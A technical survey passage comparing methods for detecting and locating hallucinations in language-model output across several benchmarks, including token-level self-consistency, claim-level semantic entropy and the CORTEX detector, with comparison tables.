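Some uncertainty methods can locate an error. In the LM-Polygraph benchmark, claim-conditioned probability (CCP) and the probability of the whole answer were among the five best methods on question answering when the researchers had access to the models' probabilities. CCP also ranked first on claims. P(True) was mostly no better than random on question answering with these models, but it scored close to claim probability in the English claims test.

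HalluEntity gives a different order. This table compares the AUROC scores from the three benchmarks:

| Method | HalluEntity (Llama 3 8B as proxy) | LM-Polygraph (English claims by Mistral 7B) | MUCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Entropy | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| CCP | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| SAR | 0.67 | – | 0.75 |
| Focus | 0.78 | – | – |

The benchmarks label different units, so only the ranking within each column is meaningful. CCP leads in the two benchmarks that use the writing model's own probabilities, but ties for last in HalluEntity. A likely reason is that HalluEntity uses Llama as a proxy to score ChatGPT's text. CCP depends on a model's alternatives for each word, and Llama's may have little to do with ChatGPT's. The treatment of neutral words could also matter, since MUCH leaves common words out of each claim's score, while HalluEntity counts neutral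 words as correct entities.

Focus might also rank first on MUCH, but Dentan and colleagues left it out because it needs the model's attention weights. The fast software that most developers now use to run models doesn't provide them.

PsiloQA has results for likelihood, CCP and Focus in 14 languages. Rykov and colleagues found that token probability alone reached an IoU of 46% in English but only 22% in Farsi, even though they tuned the threshold for each language. Part of the gap may exist because the share of hallucinated text differs between the two languages.

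These comparisons leave out many of the best methods for whole answers because those methods compare samples and don't score individual tokens or claims. Vashurin and colleagues' results by length show why this omission matters. The scores below are prediction rejection ratios for whole outputs, where 1 is perfect. DegMat measures how closely the sampled outputs agree in meaning.

| Method | Outputs of 1–2 characters | Outputs of 211–1,000 characters |
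|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| CCP | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| DegMat | 0.64 | 0.63 |

Answer probability was best on the shortest outputs and DegMat on the longest. Length may not be the only cause, because the type of task changes with it: multiple-choice answers are very short and summaries are not. The methods that did best on long outputs can't locate an error without some adaptation, even though long outputs are where readers most need to know which part is wrong.

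### Comparing samples token by token

One adaptation, used by Wastl and colleagues in their entry to Mu-SHROOM, is to match the words of an answer with those of other samples. They had the model that wrote each answer produce at least 30 more answers to the same question. For each token in the original, an alignment program found the most similar token in every new answer and measured how close the two were. They scored each token by the median of these similarities and counted tokens below a threshold as hallucinated. They set a separate threshold for each model, using labelled validation answers.

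They also tried the same procedure with answers from GPT-4o-mini instead of the writing model's samples. This version, which they call GPT-consistency, measures disagreement with a stronger model rather than the writing model's uncertainty.

| Method | Average IoU, ten languages | Average IoU, four languages with no validation answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mark every character | 37.5% | 26.9% |
| Self-consistency | 40.9% | 28.1% |
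| GPT-consistency | 46.9% | 41.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini with a two-step prompt | 51.7% | 49.9% |

Self-consistency was barely better than marking everything, and in Swedish it was seven points worse. It did better on answers from models with more than 8 billion parameters, where it usually beat the prompt, although some of these models wrote very few of the answers.

Matching tokens is difficult. For example, if the original answer is "Curie was born in Paris in 1867" and a new sample is "She was born in Warsaw", "Paris" would probably match "Warsaw". Both are European capitals, so their similarity could be high enough to hide the contradiction. "1867" has no counterpart in the sample, so it could get a low score despite being correct.

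The low sampling temperature may also have hurt self-consistency. Wastl and colleagues used temperatures of 0.1 to 0.3 to stay close to the settings that had produced the original answers, but Kuhn and colleagues got their best results at 0.5.

### Turning claims into questions

Vashurin and colleagues write that sampling methods can't work on individual claims, because a second sampled biography may leave out many of the claims in the first. Yeh and colleagues excluded semantic entropy from HalluEntity because it doesn't produce token scores. Both points hold when each sample is a whole new text, but a program can also prompt the model about one claim at a time.

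In their *Nature* paper, Farquhar and colleagues measured uncertainty for individual claims in biographies. A language model split each biography into claims and wrote questions that each claim would answer. The model under test then answered each question several times without seeing the biography. The researchers grouped these answers and the original claim by meaning, calculated the semantic entropy for each question, and averaged it over all the questions for that claim.

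Suppose the biography says that Curie was born in Paris. The question is "Where was Marie Curie born?", and three new answers all say Warsaw. With the original claim, one of the four answers means Paris and three mean Warsaw:

$$-(0.25 \ln 0.25 + 0.75 \ln 0.75) \approx 0.56$$

If all three new answers had said Paris, the entropy would be zero.

This procedure works better than token probabilities for errors that follow from earlier errors. In the biography, a false statement about Curie's childhood in Paris may have a high probability because "Paris" is already in the text. A new question removes that context, so the model may give a different answer. The advantage disappears if the question repeats the mistake, as in "Which school in Paris did Curie attend as a child?"

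The method also takes a lot of computation. A biography with 30 claims, two questions per claim and three answers per question needs 180 extra answers, besides the work of writing the questions and comparing the answers. The method scores each claim as a whole, so it doesn't identify which words are wrong. The claim tests in LM-Polygraph and MUCH don't include the method, so they can't show whether it is better than CCP.

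### The same methods on both kinds of label

A dataset that labels the parts of an answer can also test a method on whole answers, but the result depends on how researchers turn those labels into one label for the answer. *MMD-Flagger* (2025) uses MUCH to test detectors on whole answers and counts an answer as hallucinated only if more than half of it is. An answer with one false claim out of three therefore counts as sound, though the usual rule would count it as hallucinated. The choice of rule affects many answers, because about 60% of the answers in MUCH contain at least one false claim, and on average half the claims in such an answer are false.

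In 2026, Furumai and colleagues tested the same methods on tokens and on whole answers, using RAGTruth and HalluRAG. Their own detector, CORTEX, has an open model process each answer with and without the retrieved documents, then measures how the internal state for each token changes. The documents should have a more coherent effect on tokens they support. CORTEX had the best token-level scores on both datasets with each of the three open models they tried. However, the competing methods scored whole answers, so the researchers had to modify them to score tokens, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

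CORTEX smooths token scores on the assumption that neighbouring tokens usually have the same label, and it uses different settings for token-level and answer-level tests. For token-level tests, the assumed chance that the next token has the same label is 99.3%, which corresponds to runs of about 140 tokens. For answer-level tests it is 93%, or about 14 tokens. An answer's score is its highest token score, so heavy smoothing could flatten a short peak that marks the only error. A developer who tuned the detector on answer labels could therefore choose a poor setting for locating the incorrect words.
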